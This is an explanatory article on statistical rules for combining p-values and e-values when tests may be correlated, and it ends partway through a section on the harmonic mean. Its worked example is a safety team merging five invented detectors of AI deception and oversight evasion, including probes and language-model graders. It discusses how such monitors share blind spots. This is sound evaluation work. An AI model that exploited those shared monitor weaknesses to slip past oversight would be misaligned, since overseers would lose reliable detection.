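# Combining evidence under unknown dependence with p-values and e-values

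## The problem: several results, one hypothesis, unknown correlation

Combining evidence means turning the results of several tests into one verdict on a single claim. A medical researcher does it with several trials of one drug, and a safety team does it when several detectors have examined the same AI system. If the results are independent, older methods such as Fisher's, which multiplies the p-values together, work well. Often, though, nobody knows whether they are independent. Two detectors may both react to the same harmless oddity, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. Statisticians have therefore developed rules that keep the chance of a false positive below a set limit however the results are related. Some of these rules use the familiar p-value, and others use the much newer e-value. The guarantee comes with a lower chance of detecting a real effect.

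### One claim, one test

The null hypothesis is the claim being tested, and rejecting it means concluding that it is false. For an AI system, the null hypothesis can be that the system belongs to a reference class judged safe, so rejecting it means raising an alarm. This choice of null hypothesis has its own difficulties.

Suppose an evaluator sends a system 20 harmful requests and decides beforehand to raise the alarm if it complies with five or more. A safe system complies with each request with probability 0.1, independently of the others, so it triggers the alarm with probability 0.043. This is the false alarm rate, or Type I error rate, which is the probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. A dangerous system that complies with probability 0.3 triggers the alarm with probability 0.76. This is the test's power, the probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is false.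 Power depends on how often the dangerous system complies, and against one that complies 40% of the time, the same test has power 0.95. Raising the threshold to six compliances lowers the false alarm rate to 0.011, but it also lowers the power against the 0.3 system to 0.58.

A p-value lets the evaluator report the result without choosing a single threshold. It is a number between 0 and 1 that, if the null hypothesis is true, falls at or below any level a with probability at most a. In the example, it is the chance that a safe system would do at least as badly as the one tested. This chance is 0.133 for four compliances, 0.043 for five, and 0.011 for six. An evaluator who rejects whenever the p-value is at most 0.05 therefore keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%. This guarantee applies to the procedure, so a p-value of 0.011 does not mean that the system has a 1.1% chance of being safe.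 Calculating that chance would also require an assumption about how common safe systems are.

### E-values: a bet against the null hypothesis

An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large e-values are evidence against the null hypothesis, as small p-values are. An e-value can be read as the result of a bet, and *Testing by betting* (Shafer, 2021) proposes reporting statistical evidence in general this way. Someone who asserts a probability distribution should be willing to sell any payoff for its expected value under that distribution. Before the outcome is known, a sceptic chooses a payoff that can never be negative and buys it at that price. If the bet multiplies the sceptic's money by a large factor, that factor measures the evidence against the distribution. Shafer suggests that a factor of 5 might merit attention and that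 a factor of 100 or 1000 might count as conclusive.

An ordinary test at the 5% level is a bet of this kind. The sceptic pays $1 and receives $20 if the result lands in the rejection region, and nothing otherwise. Under the null hypothesis the expected payoff is 0.05 × $20 = $1, so the bet is fair. E-values also allow graded payoffs, not just all-or-nothing ones.

The natural graded payoff for the 20 harmful requests is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed results if the compliance rate is 0.3 divided by their probability if it is 0.1. Each compliance multiplies the sceptic's dollar by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, about 0.78. For a safe system, the average factor per request is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) = 1, so this bet is also fair. Five compliances give an e-value of 5.6, six give 21.6, and seven give 83.

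This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Let P be the distribution under the null hypothesis and Q any alternative. If we multiply the ratio Q(y)/P(y) by P(y) and sum over all outcomes y, we get the sum of Q(y), which is 1. Shafer also proves that, conversely, every fair bet against a single distribution P is the likelihood ratio of some alternative to P, even if the bettor had no alternative in mind.

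However, a null hypothesis such as "this system belongs to the safe class" usually allows more than one distribution, because safe systems differ. An e-value must then have expected value at most 1 under every distribution that the null hypothesis allows. If the safe class contains all systems that comply at most 10% of the time, the ratio above meets this condition. For a system that complies 5% of the time, each request multiplies the dollar by 0.89 on average, and the expected e-value after 20 requests is about 0.09. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) describes e-values as generalisations of likelihood ratios in this sense. The classical generalised likelihood ratio, which divides one maximised likelihood by another, is not an e-value.

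An e-value of 20 or more permits rejection at the 5% level, and the reason is Markov's inequality, which takes only a few lines to prove. Write E for the e-value as a random quantity, before the data are in. Whenever E is at least 20, E/20 is at least 1. Whenever E is below 20, E/20 is still at least 0. So E/20 is never smaller than the quantity that equals 1 when E ≥ 20 and 0 otherwise, and the expected value of that quantity is just the probability that E ≥ 20. Under the null hypothesis, then,

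P(E ≥ 20) ≤ (expected value of E)/20 ≤ 1/20 = 0.05.

The same steps with 1/a in place of 20 give a test at any level a. In betting terms, if a game does not favour the player, the chance of multiplying a stake by at least 20 is at most 1 in 20.

The proof uses only the expected value of E, so it holds whatever the shape of E's distribution, but the resulting test is usually stricter than it needs to be. Only the all-or-nothing ticket reaches the 5% limit exactly. The graded bet on the harmful requests reaches 20 at six compliances, so its true false alarm rate is 1.1%. Five compliances fall short, though their p-value of 0.043 would have raised an alarm. Ramdas and Wang show the same gap for a normally distributed statistic. The p-value reaches 0.01 when the statistic is 2.58 away from zero, while one typical e-value reaches 100 only at 3.27.

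One over an e-value is always a valid p-value, by the inequality just proved, but one over a p-value need not be an e-value. If a p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the null hypothesis, the expected value of 1/p is infinite, so 1/p is not an e-value. Shafer explains this in terms of betting. A sceptic who had known the outcome in advance could have bought the all-or-nothing ticket that pays exactly 1/p, but it would be cheating to pretend to have known it.

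### Tests in parallel and tests in series

Vovk and Wang (2020), in *E-values*, call combining several results that bear on one claim "multiple testing of a single hypothesis". Unlike testing many hypotheses to find which are false, it leads to a single decision about one claim, so the analyst needs a combination rule, a formula that turns the several p-values or e-values into one. This is difficult because each result is only guaranteed to be valid on its own. Knowing that five p-values are each valid, for example, doesn't determine how often all five will be small together.

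The statistician I. J. Good distinguished in 1958 between tests in parallel and tests in series. Tests are in parallel when they all use the same evidence, as when an analyst computes five different statistics from one batch of transcripts. They are in series when each uses separate evidence, as when one team tests a drug on patients in Leeds and another later tests it on different patients in Lyon. If each test is treated as a bet, the winnings from one bet in a series can go into the next, because the next outcome is still open, whereas bets in parallel all settle together. Vovk, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, accept that independence may be a justified assumption for tests in series, but they focus mostly on tests in parallel, where that justification is missing.

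### Five danger signals about one AI system

Detectors for AI systems tend to be closer to the parallel case. A danger signal is the output of one test, monitor or evaluation meant to indicate that a system is dangerous. Suppose a team has five danger signals for one system, each already a valid p-value. The example and its figures are invented. In the table, a probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and a grader is a second language model that scores the first model's behaviour.

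| Danger signal | p-value |
|---|---|
| Probe on the system's activations while it answers a set of prompts | 0.003 |
| Grader scoring the answers to those prompts for deception | 0.02 |
| The same grader scoring longer tasks for attempts to evade oversight | 0.04 |
| A second probe on the activations during the longer tasks | 0.09 |
| Rule-based monitor counting unusual commands in the longer tasks | 0.30 |

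The false alarm rate depends on how these signals vary together when the system is safe. The top two signals share their prompts, so if the set happens to contain several that provoke odd but innocent answers, both p-values fall. The two probes share the model's internals, so an unusual but harmless way of representing fiction could trigger both. A grader that mistakes stories about deception for deception will make that mistake wherever it is used. Even with fresh prompts and graders, all five detectors would still examine the same system, so if it is safe but unusual, its quirks could affect all five signals.

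The shared grader is the part of this problem that researchers have measured. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (May 2026) examined nine language models that graded items with known answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The paper uses a formula from survey sampling, 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), to convert this into an effective number of 2.18 independent judges. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar reduction, from ten judges to an effective 3.51. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Two judges that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

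These are correlations between graders' mistakes on labelled items, and their values do not carry over to probes or monitors. A team also could not plug "2.18 judges" into a test and keep its guarantee, because the false alarm rate of a combined test can depend on how often all the signals go wrong at once, which an average over pairs does not determine.

### What a single set of p-values cannot show

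The team cannot estimate the correlation from the five p-values alone, because correlation is a pattern over repetitions and the team has only one. Similarly, someone who tosses two fair coins once and sees two heads cannot tell whether the coins are independent or wired to match. Independent coins give two heads a quarter of the time and wired coins half the time, so only more tosses could distinguish them. Five small p-values could likewise come from one fluke that all five detectors picked up, or from a real danger that each detected on its own. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* that independence is often very difficult or impossible to verify from a single set of p-values.

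Vovk and colleagues point out that a combined test assuming independence jointly tests the null hypothesis and the independence of the results. When it rejects, either could be false, and a single set of p-values can't show which. For the AI team, this means an alarm might come from the system or from the way the detectors overlap.

Two extreme cases show how much the dependence between the signals matters. The five signals could be fully independent, or they could be perfectly dependent, meaning that they are a single result reported five times and all five p-values are equal. The p-values in the table are not equal, so perfect dependence serves here only as a benchmark, as it does for Chen and colleagues, who consider it of little practical interest in itself. The probabilities below hold for a safe system whose p-values are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

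| Event, if the system is safe | Five independent results | One result reported five times |
|---|---|---|
| At least one p-value is 0.05 or less | 0.226 | 0.05 |
| The smallest p-value is 0.003 or less | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| All five p-values are 0.30 or less | 0.0024 | 0.30 |

If a team raises the alarm whenever any of five independent signals has a p-value of 0.05 or less, its false alarm rate is 22.6%, more than four times the 5% it assumes. To bring the rate back to 5%, it must lower the threshold for the smallest p-value to 1 − 0.95^(1/5), or about 0.0102. If the five signals are copies of one result, the 0.05 threshold is already correct. The smallest observed p-value, 0.003, is below both thresholds. At the 1% level, the thresholds are 0.0020 for independent signals and 0.01 for copies, so 0.003 justifies rejection if the signals are copies but not if they are independent.

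The bottom row of the table shows the opposite effect. If the five signals are independent, a safe system has only about a one in 400 chance that none of them comes out above 0.30, so this result is strong evidence against safety. If the signals are copies, it is almost no evidence. Neither extreme is therefore always the cautious assumption. Assuming independence is stricter for a rule that uses the smallest p-value, but it can lead to too many false alarms for a rule that rewards agreement. Other kinds of dependence can be worse than either extreme, including ones where a low value on one signal makes a low value on another less likely. Arbitrary dependence means making no assumption about how the results are related, and a combination rule is worst-case valid if it keeps its promised false alarm rate under every possible dependence.

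## Fisher's and Stouffer's methods, and how correlation breaks them

Fisher's and Stouffer's methods both assume that the results being combined are independent. Ronald Fisher, whose method is the better known, stated this assumption himself. *The poolr Package for Combining Independent and Dependent p Values* (Viechtbauer and Cinar, 2022) quotes his 1932 description of the problem, in which "a number of quite independent tests of significance" have been made. Few or none of the tests are convincing alone, but together their p-values look lower than chance would make them.

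### Fisher's method

Fisher's method combines p-values by multiplying them. The product is not itself a p-value, because multiplying numbers below 1 gives a smaller number. Five unremarkable p-values of 0.5, for example, multiply to about 0.03. The combined p-value is the probability that five independent p-values would have a product that small or smaller if the null hypothesis were true.

Logarithms make this easy to work out. Suppose a p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the null hypothesis. Then −ln p is greater than t exactly when p is less than e^(−t), which happens with probability e^(−t). Waiting times follow the same distribution when events occur at random at an average rate of one per minute. Adding up −ln p for K independent p-values is therefore like waiting for K events, one after another. The total wait exceeds s minutes if fewer than K events occur in the first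 s minutes, and the Poisson formula gives the probability of that:

combined p-value = e^(−s) × (1 + s + s²/2! + … + s^(K−1)/(K−1)!)

Here s is the sum of the −ln p terms. Textbooks usually double it to get X², which follows a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of the sum of 2K squared independent standard normal variables.

For the five danger signals, the product of the p-values is 6.48 × 10⁻⁸, so s is 16.55, X² is 33.1, and the combined p-value is 0.00026. Five p-values of 0.5 give a combined p-value of 0.73.

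### Stouffer's method

Stouffer's method converts each p-value into a z-score, the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. A p-value of 0.05 becomes 1.645, and a p-value of 0.5 becomes 0. Under the null hypothesis, each z-score has variance 1. If the z-scores are independent, their variances add, so the sum of K z-scores has variance K. Dividing the sum by √K gives a standard normal variable, which the method converts back into a p-value.

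The five signals have z-scores of 2.75, 2.05, 1.75, 1.34 and 0.52, which sum to 8.42. Stouffer's method divides this sum by √5 to get 3.76, which gives a combined p-value of 0.00008. This is lower than Fisher's result because the evidence is spread over several signals. Fisher's method responds more strongly to a single very small p-value. If one signal gave 0.0001 and the other four gave 0.5, Fisher's method would return 0.008 and Stouffer's 0.048.

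### Five copies of one result

Now suppose the five signals are really one result reported five times, with a p-value of 0.05 each time. The combined p-value should still be 0.05, but Fisher's method gives 0.0009 and Stouffer's gives 0.0001.

At the 5% level with five results, Fisher's method rejects when X² is at least 18.31. If all five p-values equal p, then X² = −10 ln p, so the method rejects when p is at most e^(−1.831), which is 0.160. A safe system produces a p-value that low 16% of the time, so the false alarm rate is 16% instead of 5%. Chen and colleagues describe the method as comparing the geometric mean of the p-values with a threshold. For five independent results at the 5% level, the correct threshold is 0.160. If the five p-values are identical, their geometric mean is that same p-value, so the threshold should be 0.05. It has to be lower still to hold under every possible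 dependence.

Stouffer's method goes wrong in the same way. The five equal z-scores add up to 5z, and dividing by √5 gives √5 × z. The method rejects when this reaches 1.645, so z only has to reach 0.736, which happens 23% of the time for a safe system.

Stricter levels don't help. The rates fall, but they fall much more slowly than the promised rate.

| Promised false alarm rate | Fisher, five copies | Stouffer, five copies |
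|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.0% | 23.1% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 14.9% |
| 0.1% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

The problem gets worse with more copies of the same p-value. With 20 copies and a target false alarm rate of 5%, Fisher's method raises a false alarm 25% of the time and Stouffer's 36%. As the number of copies grows, these rates approach 37% and 50%. Fisher's rate approaches 37% because the geometric mean of many independent p-values settles near 1/e, or about 0.37, so the method treats any geometric mean clearly below 0.37 as significant.

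Weak positive correlation also inflates the false alarm rate, especially when there are many signals. If every pair of K z-scores has correlation ρ, their sum has variance K + K(K − 1)ρ, so the correlation term grows roughly as K². For jointly normal z-scores with ρ = 0.1 and an intended false alarm rate of 5%, Stouffer's method has an actual rate of 8% with five signals and 25% with 50. Negative correlation lowers the rate. If five jointly normal z-scores all have pairwise correlation −0.25, the lowest value possible for five, their sum is always zero and the method never raises an alarm.

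### Repairing Stouffer's method when the correlation is known

In 1985 the psychologist Michael Strube proposed correcting for correlation by dividing the sum of the z-scores by its true standard deviation, which comes from the variance formula, instead of by √K. If the five danger signals have pairwise correlation 0.5 when the system is safe, the variance of the sum is 5 + 2 × 10 × 0.5 = 15, since there are ten pairs. The test statistic becomes 8.42/√15 = 2.17, and the combined p-value rises from 0.00008 to 0.015.

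| Correlation between every pair of z-scores | Variance of the sum | Combined p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.00008 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 0.015 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 25 | 0.046 |

At the 1% level, the conclusion about the system changes at a correlation of about 0.40. A team that doesn't know whether the correlation between its detectors is above or below 0.40 cannot use this method to decide.

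Dividing by √15 has the same effect as counting the five signals as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.67 independent ones. The same survey-sampling formula reduced nine AI judges to an effective 2.18. Geneticists often instead calculate the effective number of tests from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much variation the tests share. Viechtbauer and Cinar list four such formulas. For five signals with all correlations equal to 0.5, these formulas give 3, 4, 4.2 and 5 effective tests, so all four correct too little. With 3, Stouffer's method would return a p-value of 0.0018, about an eighth of the correct value.

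Even the exact correction requires the z-scores to be jointly normal, which means that every weighted sum of them is normal. Each z-score can be normal on its own without this being true. Suppose two detectors are run on safe systems. In 90% of runs their p-values are equal and above 0.1. In the other 10% the two p-values add up to 0.1, so one might be 0.01 and the other 0.09. Each p-value is still valid on its own. A cautious team assumes a correlation of 1, the highest possible, and so rejects at the 5% level when the average of the two z-scores reaches 1.645. The average reaches 1.645 in every run where the p-values add up to 0.1, so the false alarm rate is 10%, and assuming any lower correlation would make the test less strict.

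*A Note on Combining Dependent Tests of Significance* (1998) derives an unbiased estimator and a confidence region for the correlation in Stouffer-type tests. The correlation ρ can be estimated from a single set of results if we assume that it is the same for all pairs, because the sample variance of the z-scores then has an expected value of 1 − ρ. The five signals have a sample variance of 0.68, which gives an estimate of 0.32. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.25, the lowest possible value, to 0.75, where the combined p-value is 0.03. The estimate is therefore very imprecise, and the overlaps between the five detectors make the assumption of equal correlations implausible.

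### Brown's correction to Fisher's method

When p-values are correlated, Fisher's sum of logarithms no longer follows a chi-squared distribution, so his method has no equally simple exact correction. In 1975 Morton Brown proposed approximating X² by a constant c times a chi-squared variable with f degrees of freedom, choosing c and f to match the mean and variance of X².

The mean of X² is 2K under any dependence. The variance of X² is 4K plus twice the sum, over all pairs, of the covariances between the −2 ln p terms. Matching this mean and variance to those of c times a chi-squared variable with f degrees of freedom gives c = variance/(2 × mean) and f = 2 × mean²/variance. To find the covariances, Brown assumed that the p-values come from one-sided tests whose statistics are jointly normal with known correlations. Each covariance is then a double integral, for which he also gave a simpler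 approximate formula.

Kost and McDermott (2002), in *Combining dependent P-values*, extended the approximation to t statistics with a common denominator, which arise when several tests use the same estimate of the noise in the data. They also improved Brown's formula for the normal case. They calculated the integral at a grid of correlations and fitted a cubic curve to the results:

covariance ≈ 3.263ρ + 0.710ρ² + 0.027ρ³

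At ρ = 1 this equals 4, the variance of a single −2 ln p term, as it should. For the five danger signals with ρ = 0.5, each covariance is 1.81. The variance of X² is then 20 + 20 × 1.81 = 56.2, compared with 20 under independence, so c is 2.81 and f is 3.56. Dividing 33.1 by 2.81 gives 11.8, and the combined p-value is about 0.013, close to the 0.015 from the corrected Stouffer method. With ρ = 1, Brown's method gives c = 5 and f = 2, and five copies of 0.05 combine to exactly 0.05.

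Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022), in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*, tested these corrections on 30,910 human genes. People tend to inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so tests of different variants in one gene are correlated. Using the genetic data of 102 people, they randomly labelled each person a "case" or "control", so that every detected association was a false alarm. They did this 1,000 times per gene and tested at the 5% level. The uncorrected Fisher and Stouffer methods produced too many false alarms, and Fisher's method became worse as the number of variants in a gene increased. The four effective-number formulas reduced the excess for both methods but didn't remove it. Brown's method had an average false-alarm rate of 5% and varied least from gene to gene, while the corrected Stouffer method averaged slightly above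 5%. These were two-sided tests, which need a different covariance formula from one-sided tests. Brown's method did worse when the researchers deliberately used the one-sided formula for comparison.

That is good evidence for Brown's method at the 5% level, but it does not extend to much smaller levels. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Accurate p-Value Calculation for Generalized Fisher's Combination Tests Under Dependence*, simulated 20 million results for each of many correlation patterns. Brown's method was accurate at 5% but raised clearly too many false alarms at 0.1%. At a level of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, which a study needs when it tests 20,000 genes at once, the false alarm rate was at least ten times too high in more than a quarter of the settings, and about 200 times too high in the worst cases.

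The error comes from the assumed shape of the distribution, not from the covariance formula. Zhang and Wu derived the covariance exactly, and Kost and McDermott's coefficients agree with theirs to three decimal places. But two distributions can have the same mean and variance and still differ greatly in how often they produce extreme values, and a very small p-value depends only on those extremes. Zhang and Wu's method also uses the skewness and kurtosis of X², which describe its asymmetry and the weight of its tails. In their normal simulations, it kept the false alarm rate close to the intended level. With a heavier-tailed distribution, the rate was up to about twice the intended level at 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, whereas the rate for Brown's method could be hundreds of times too high.

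### Estimating the dependence from data

An analyst who doesn't know the correlations may be able to estimate the covariances from the raw data behind the tests, as Poole, Gibbs and colleagues (2016) do in *Combining dependent P-values with an empirical adaptation of Brown’s method*. Their method replaces each measurement with −2 times the logarithm of, roughly, the share of that variable's measurements that are at least as large. It then calculates the covariances between the transformed variables and uses them in Brown's formulas for c and f. Poole and colleagues report that this did better than Fisher's method and other alternatives on simulated data and on gene expression data from cancer patients.

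*Uncovering Oncogenic Mechanisms of Tumor Suppressor Genes in Breast Cancer Multi-Omics Data* uses the empirical version of Brown's method to correct for correlated p-values, a typical application. Several of its comparisons used the same control data from normal breast tissue. An unusual control sample would have affected all of them, so the p-values were correlated and Fisher's statistic was inflated. Five detectors that share a set of prompts create a similar problem.

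The empirical method does not need a known correlation, but it needs the raw data. For the AI team, that means scores from all five detectors on each of many runs by systems accepted as safe. The method is still approximate because it uses a scaled chi-squared shape and estimated covariances. Those estimates contain sampling error and will be wrong if the new system's runs differ from the old ones. *Accuracy Evaluation of the Unified P-Value from Combining Correlated P-Values* (Alves and Yu, 2014) compared many combination methods in simulations and found that those using the correlation were significantly more accurate than those ignoring it. This supports using a measured correlation, but it gives no guarantee when the correlation has not been measured.

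### What a rejection counts against

Fisher's p-value of 0.00026 could be evidence against either the system's safety or the independence of the signals. Vovk and colleagues therefore conclude that a rule assuming independence cannot be justified without convincing evidence of independence.

Every test has background assumptions, so the same argument could be made against any test. Even the test with 20 harmful requests relied on the assumption that a safe system's responses to different requests are independent. How serious the problem is depends on how likely the assumption is to fail and how much a failure would change the result. With correlated danger signals, both can be large.

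Suppose the team uses Stouffer's method at the 0.1% level. When the system is safe, the false alarm rate is 0.1% if the signals are independent and 3.7% if the z-scores have correlation 0.5. If the team puts 90% probability on independence and 10% on a correlation of 0.5, its overall false alarm rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 3.7%, or about 0.46%, which is more than four times the intended rate. About 80% of those false alarms come from the correlated case, even though the team considered it unlikely.

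A more extreme result does not remove the ambiguity, because correlation inflates the false alarm rate more at stricter thresholds. With correlation 0.5, a false alarm is about 3.4 times as likely as under independence at the 5% level, and 37 times as likely at the 0.1% level. If the system is safe, a very small combined p-value is therefore strong evidence against independence.

### When independence is justified

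The best justification for assuming independence is how the analyst collected the data. If two tests ran one after the other and nothing in one could have affected the other, the analyst does not need to infer independence from the p-values.

The p-values must be independent in every case the null hypothesis allows, and separate data does not always ensure this. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a particular system complies with at most 10% of harmful requests, and the team tests it on two separate random batches of requests. The two results are independent whatever the system's true compliance rate, and each p-value is valid if that rate is at most 10%, so Fisher's method is safe to use. Now suppose instead that the p-values come from comparing the system with a collection of other safe systems. Each p-value is then valid on average over safe systems, but an unusual safe system can get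 a low p-value on both batches. The p-values are dependent even with fresh prompts, because both depend on which system the team happened to test.

Fisher's and Stouffer's methods require slightly less than full independence. They remain valid if each p-value is valid whatever the earlier ones turned out to be. A team can therefore look at the first result before designing the second test, as long as it uses fresh data for the second test and fixes the number of tests in advance. An analyst can also multiply e-values if each one is valid whatever the earlier ones turned out to be.

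The five danger signals come from two batches of data. The first two use one set of prompts, and the other three use the longer tasks. If the team had p-values that were valid for this system, it could combine those within each batch into one p-value and then combine the two results with Fisher's method. The detectors within a batch examine the same transcripts, so the first step would need a rule that does not assume independence.

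## Rules that hold under any dependence: Bonferroni, ranked p-values and scaled averages

Bonferroni's rule multiplies the smallest p-value by K, the number of p-values, and needs no assumption about how they are related. For the five danger signals it gives 5 × 0.003 = 0.015, which justifies rejection at the 5% level but not the 1% level. Several other rules are also valid under any dependence and make more use of the remaining p-values.

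### Bonferroni's rule

A team using Bonferroni's rule at level a rejects the hypothesis that the system is safe when at least one of the K p-values is a/K or less. If the system is safe, each p-value is that low with probability at most a/K. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are related. The false alarm rate is therefore at most K × a/K = a.

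The sum is larger than the true probability when events overlap, because it counts the overlap more than once. If the low p-values never coincide, the false alarm rate can be exactly a. At the 5% level, this happens if each of the five detectors gives a p-value of 0.01 or less for a separate 1% of safe systems. Any multiplier below 5 would then allow too many false alarms.

Independent signals come close to this worst case. Five of them have a false alarm rate of 4.9% under the rule, so the rule is barely stricter than necessary. If the five signals are copies of one result, the rate is only 1%, and the rule is five times stricter than necessary.

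The union bound also allows unequal shares of the level, as long as they add up to a. Vovk and colleagues, for example, combine two p-values by taking the smaller of 3p₁ and 1.5p₂. A team that expects the first probe to be its best detector could give it half the level and each of the other four signals an eighth. The combined p-value for the five signals would then be 0.003/0.5 = 0.006. The team has to fix the shares before it sees the results, since otherwise it could always give the largest share to the smallest p-value.

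### Rules that use the ranked p-values

Bonferroni's rule uses only the smallest of the K p-values. If the smallest is 0.004, the result is the same whether or not four others are also 0.004. In 1978 Rüger proposed choosing a rank k in advance and multiplying the kth smallest p-value by K/k. Bonferroni's rule is the case k = 1.

Rüger's rule rejects at level a when at least k of the K p-values are ka/K or less. If the system is safe, the expected number of p-values that low is at most K × ka/K = ka. By Markov's inequality, which we used for e-values in section 1, the probability that at least k are that low is at most ka/k = a.

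For the five signals, the rule gives 0.015 for k = 1, 0.05 for k = 2, 0.067 for k = 3, 0.113 for k = 4 and 0.30 for k = 5. With k = K, the combined p-value is the largest one, which is valid but pointless, because an analyst who picked one signal in advance and ignored the others would never get a larger p-value. With k at the middle rank, the rule roughly doubles the median p-value.

An analyst who computes K/k times the kth smallest p-value for every rank k will want to report the smallest result, as Simes proposed in 1986. This minimum is a valid p-value if the inputs are independent, which is easy to check for two uniform p-values. Simes's rule rejects at level a if either p-value is at most a/2 or if both are at most a. The first event has probability a − a²/4. The rule also rejects when both p-values lie between a/2 and a, which adds probability a²/4, so the total is exactly a.

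Chen and colleagues note that statisticians have proved Simes's rule valid for a large class of dependence structures, but that even these assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. The rule is not worst-case valid. For example, it can fail with five signals when safe systems produce the following pattern. The range from 0 to a is divided into five bands of equal width. For each m from 1 to 5, with probability a/m, exactly m of the signals, chosen at random, have p-values in the mth band, and the others have p-values above a.

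Each signal falls in the mth band with probability (a/m) × (m/5) = a/5, as a uniform p-value should. But Simes's rule rejects in all these cases, because m of the p-values are at most ma/5. Its false alarm rate is therefore a × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or about 2.28a, which is 11.4% when the intended rate is 5%.

No other dependence makes the rule worse than this. We can prove this by giving each p-value in the mth band a score of 1/m. Whenever Simes's rule rejects, at least m p-values lie in the first m bands for some m. Each of these scores at least 1/m, so the total score is at least 1. For a safe system, the expected total score is at most 2.28a, so by Markov's inequality the total reaches 1, and hence the rule rejects, with probability at most 2.28a.

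Hommel's rule, from 1983, therefore multiplies Simes's value by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which makes the result valid under any dependence. The factor is 2.28 for five p-values, 2.93 for ten and 5.19 for a hundred. For the team's five signals, Hommel's rule gives a combined p-value of 0.034, more than twice Bonferroni's 0.015. The factor corrects for the freedom to use any rank, but the smallest p-value is the best choice here anyway, so Simes's value equals Bonferroni's before the factor is applied.

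### The lowest value a symmetric rule can reach

Simes's value is still useful as a lower bound. Vovk and colleagues prove that no worst-case valid rule can give a smaller combined p-value if it is symmetric, meaning that the order of the p-values doesn't affect the result.

The five signals illustrate the proof. Their Simes value is 0.015, and dividing it by 5 gives 0.003. By the definition of the Simes value, the kth smallest p-value is at least k times 0.003, so the five ranked p-values are at least 0.003, 0.006, 0.009, 0.012 and 0.015. A combination rule never gives a larger result when its inputs get smaller. So if a symmetric rule gives v for the real signals, it gives some w no larger than v for these five multiples of 0.003.

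Suppose that on safe systems the detectors give the five multiples in random order with probability 0.015, and otherwise all give 1. Each detector then gives each multiple with probability 0.003. Its p-value is 0.003 or less with probability 0.003, 0.006 or less with probability 0.006, and so on, so it is valid on its own. The rule is symmetric, so it gives w whatever the order, and its combined p-value is w or less with probability at least 0.015. A valid p-value is w or less with probability at most w, so w is at least 0.015, and so is v.

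The same argument works for any set of p-values once Simes's value divided by K replaces 0.003. The limit can't be any higher, because Simes's value always equals the result of one of Rüger's rules, all of which are valid. But the rank whose rule reaches the limit varies with the p-values, and no single valid rule always reaches it.

Bonferroni's rule reaches the limit for the five danger signals. To get a combined p-value below 0.015, a team must either treat the signals unequally, as in the example that puts half of the level on the first probe, or assume something about their dependence. Fisher's 0.00026 and Stouffer's 0.00008 are lower only because those methods assume independence.

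### Why a plain average fails

The mean of valid p-values is not always a valid p-value, though it seems a natural summary, especially if all the tests are about equally good. Let P₁ be uniform between 0 and 1. Let P₂ equal 2a − P₁ when P₁ is at most 2a, and P₁ otherwise. P₂ is also uniform, because subtracting from 2a only reverses the range from 0 to 2a. The mean of the two is exactly a when P₁ is at most 2a, and otherwise it equals P₁, which is above 2a. The mean is therefore at most a with probability 2a, twice the limit for a valid p-value.

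With a = 0.05, these are the two detectors from section 2 for which the corrected Stouffer method failed. Rejecting when their p-values average 0.05 or less gives the same false alarm rate of 10%.

More signals don't remove the problem, because three p-values can also vary while their mean stays fixed. Let x be a p-value between 0 and 2a. Let the second be x + a if x is at most a, and x − a if it is larger. Let the third be 3a minus the other two. Each is then uniform between 0 and 2a. One such triple and one pair make five signals whose mean is exactly a with probability 2a. Any larger number of signals can be built from pairs and triples in the same way.

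### Twice the mean and e times the geometric mean

Doubling the mean of the p-values gives a valid p-value under any dependence. Ludger Rüschendorf proved this, and Xiao-Li Meng later found it independently while studying posterior predictive p-values, which are Bayesian p-values that are themselves averages. The construction above shows that no factor below 2 is enough.

Suppose a rule rejects when the mean of K p-values is t or less, and let q be its false alarm rate. Over cases with total probability q, a uniform p-value has the lowest possible average, q/2, only when those cases are exactly the ones in which it is at most q. Each p-value therefore averages at least q/2 over the false alarms, and so does the mean of all K. But the mean is at most t in every false alarm, so q/2 is at most t, and q is at most 2t. To keep the rate at or below 5%, the team must reject only when the mean is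 0.025 or less. The five signals have a mean of 0.0906, so their combined p-value is twice that, 0.181.

Replacing each p-value by its logarithm gives the factor for the geometric mean. The average of ln u between 0 and q is ln q − 1, so over the false alarms, which have probability q, the logarithm of the geometric mean averages at least ln q − 1. If the rule rejects when the geometric mean is t or less, that average is also at most ln t, so q is at most e × t. Lutz Mattner had already noticed that this factor of e is enough. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, worked out the exact factors, which are 2 for two p-values and 2.70 for five, and approach e = 2.718 as K grows. They see no practical point in using anything other than e for five or more p-values.

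The geometric mean of the five signals is 0.0365, which gives a combined p-value of 0.099. At the 5% level, the worst-case threshold for the geometric mean is 0.05/e, or about 0.018, compared with 0.160 for Fisher's method.

### The harmonic mean

The harmonic mean is 1 divided by the average of 1/p, so the smallest p-values influence it most. For the five signals the reciprocals are 333.3, 50, 25, 11.1 and 3.3. Their average is 84.6, and the harmonic mean is 0.0118.

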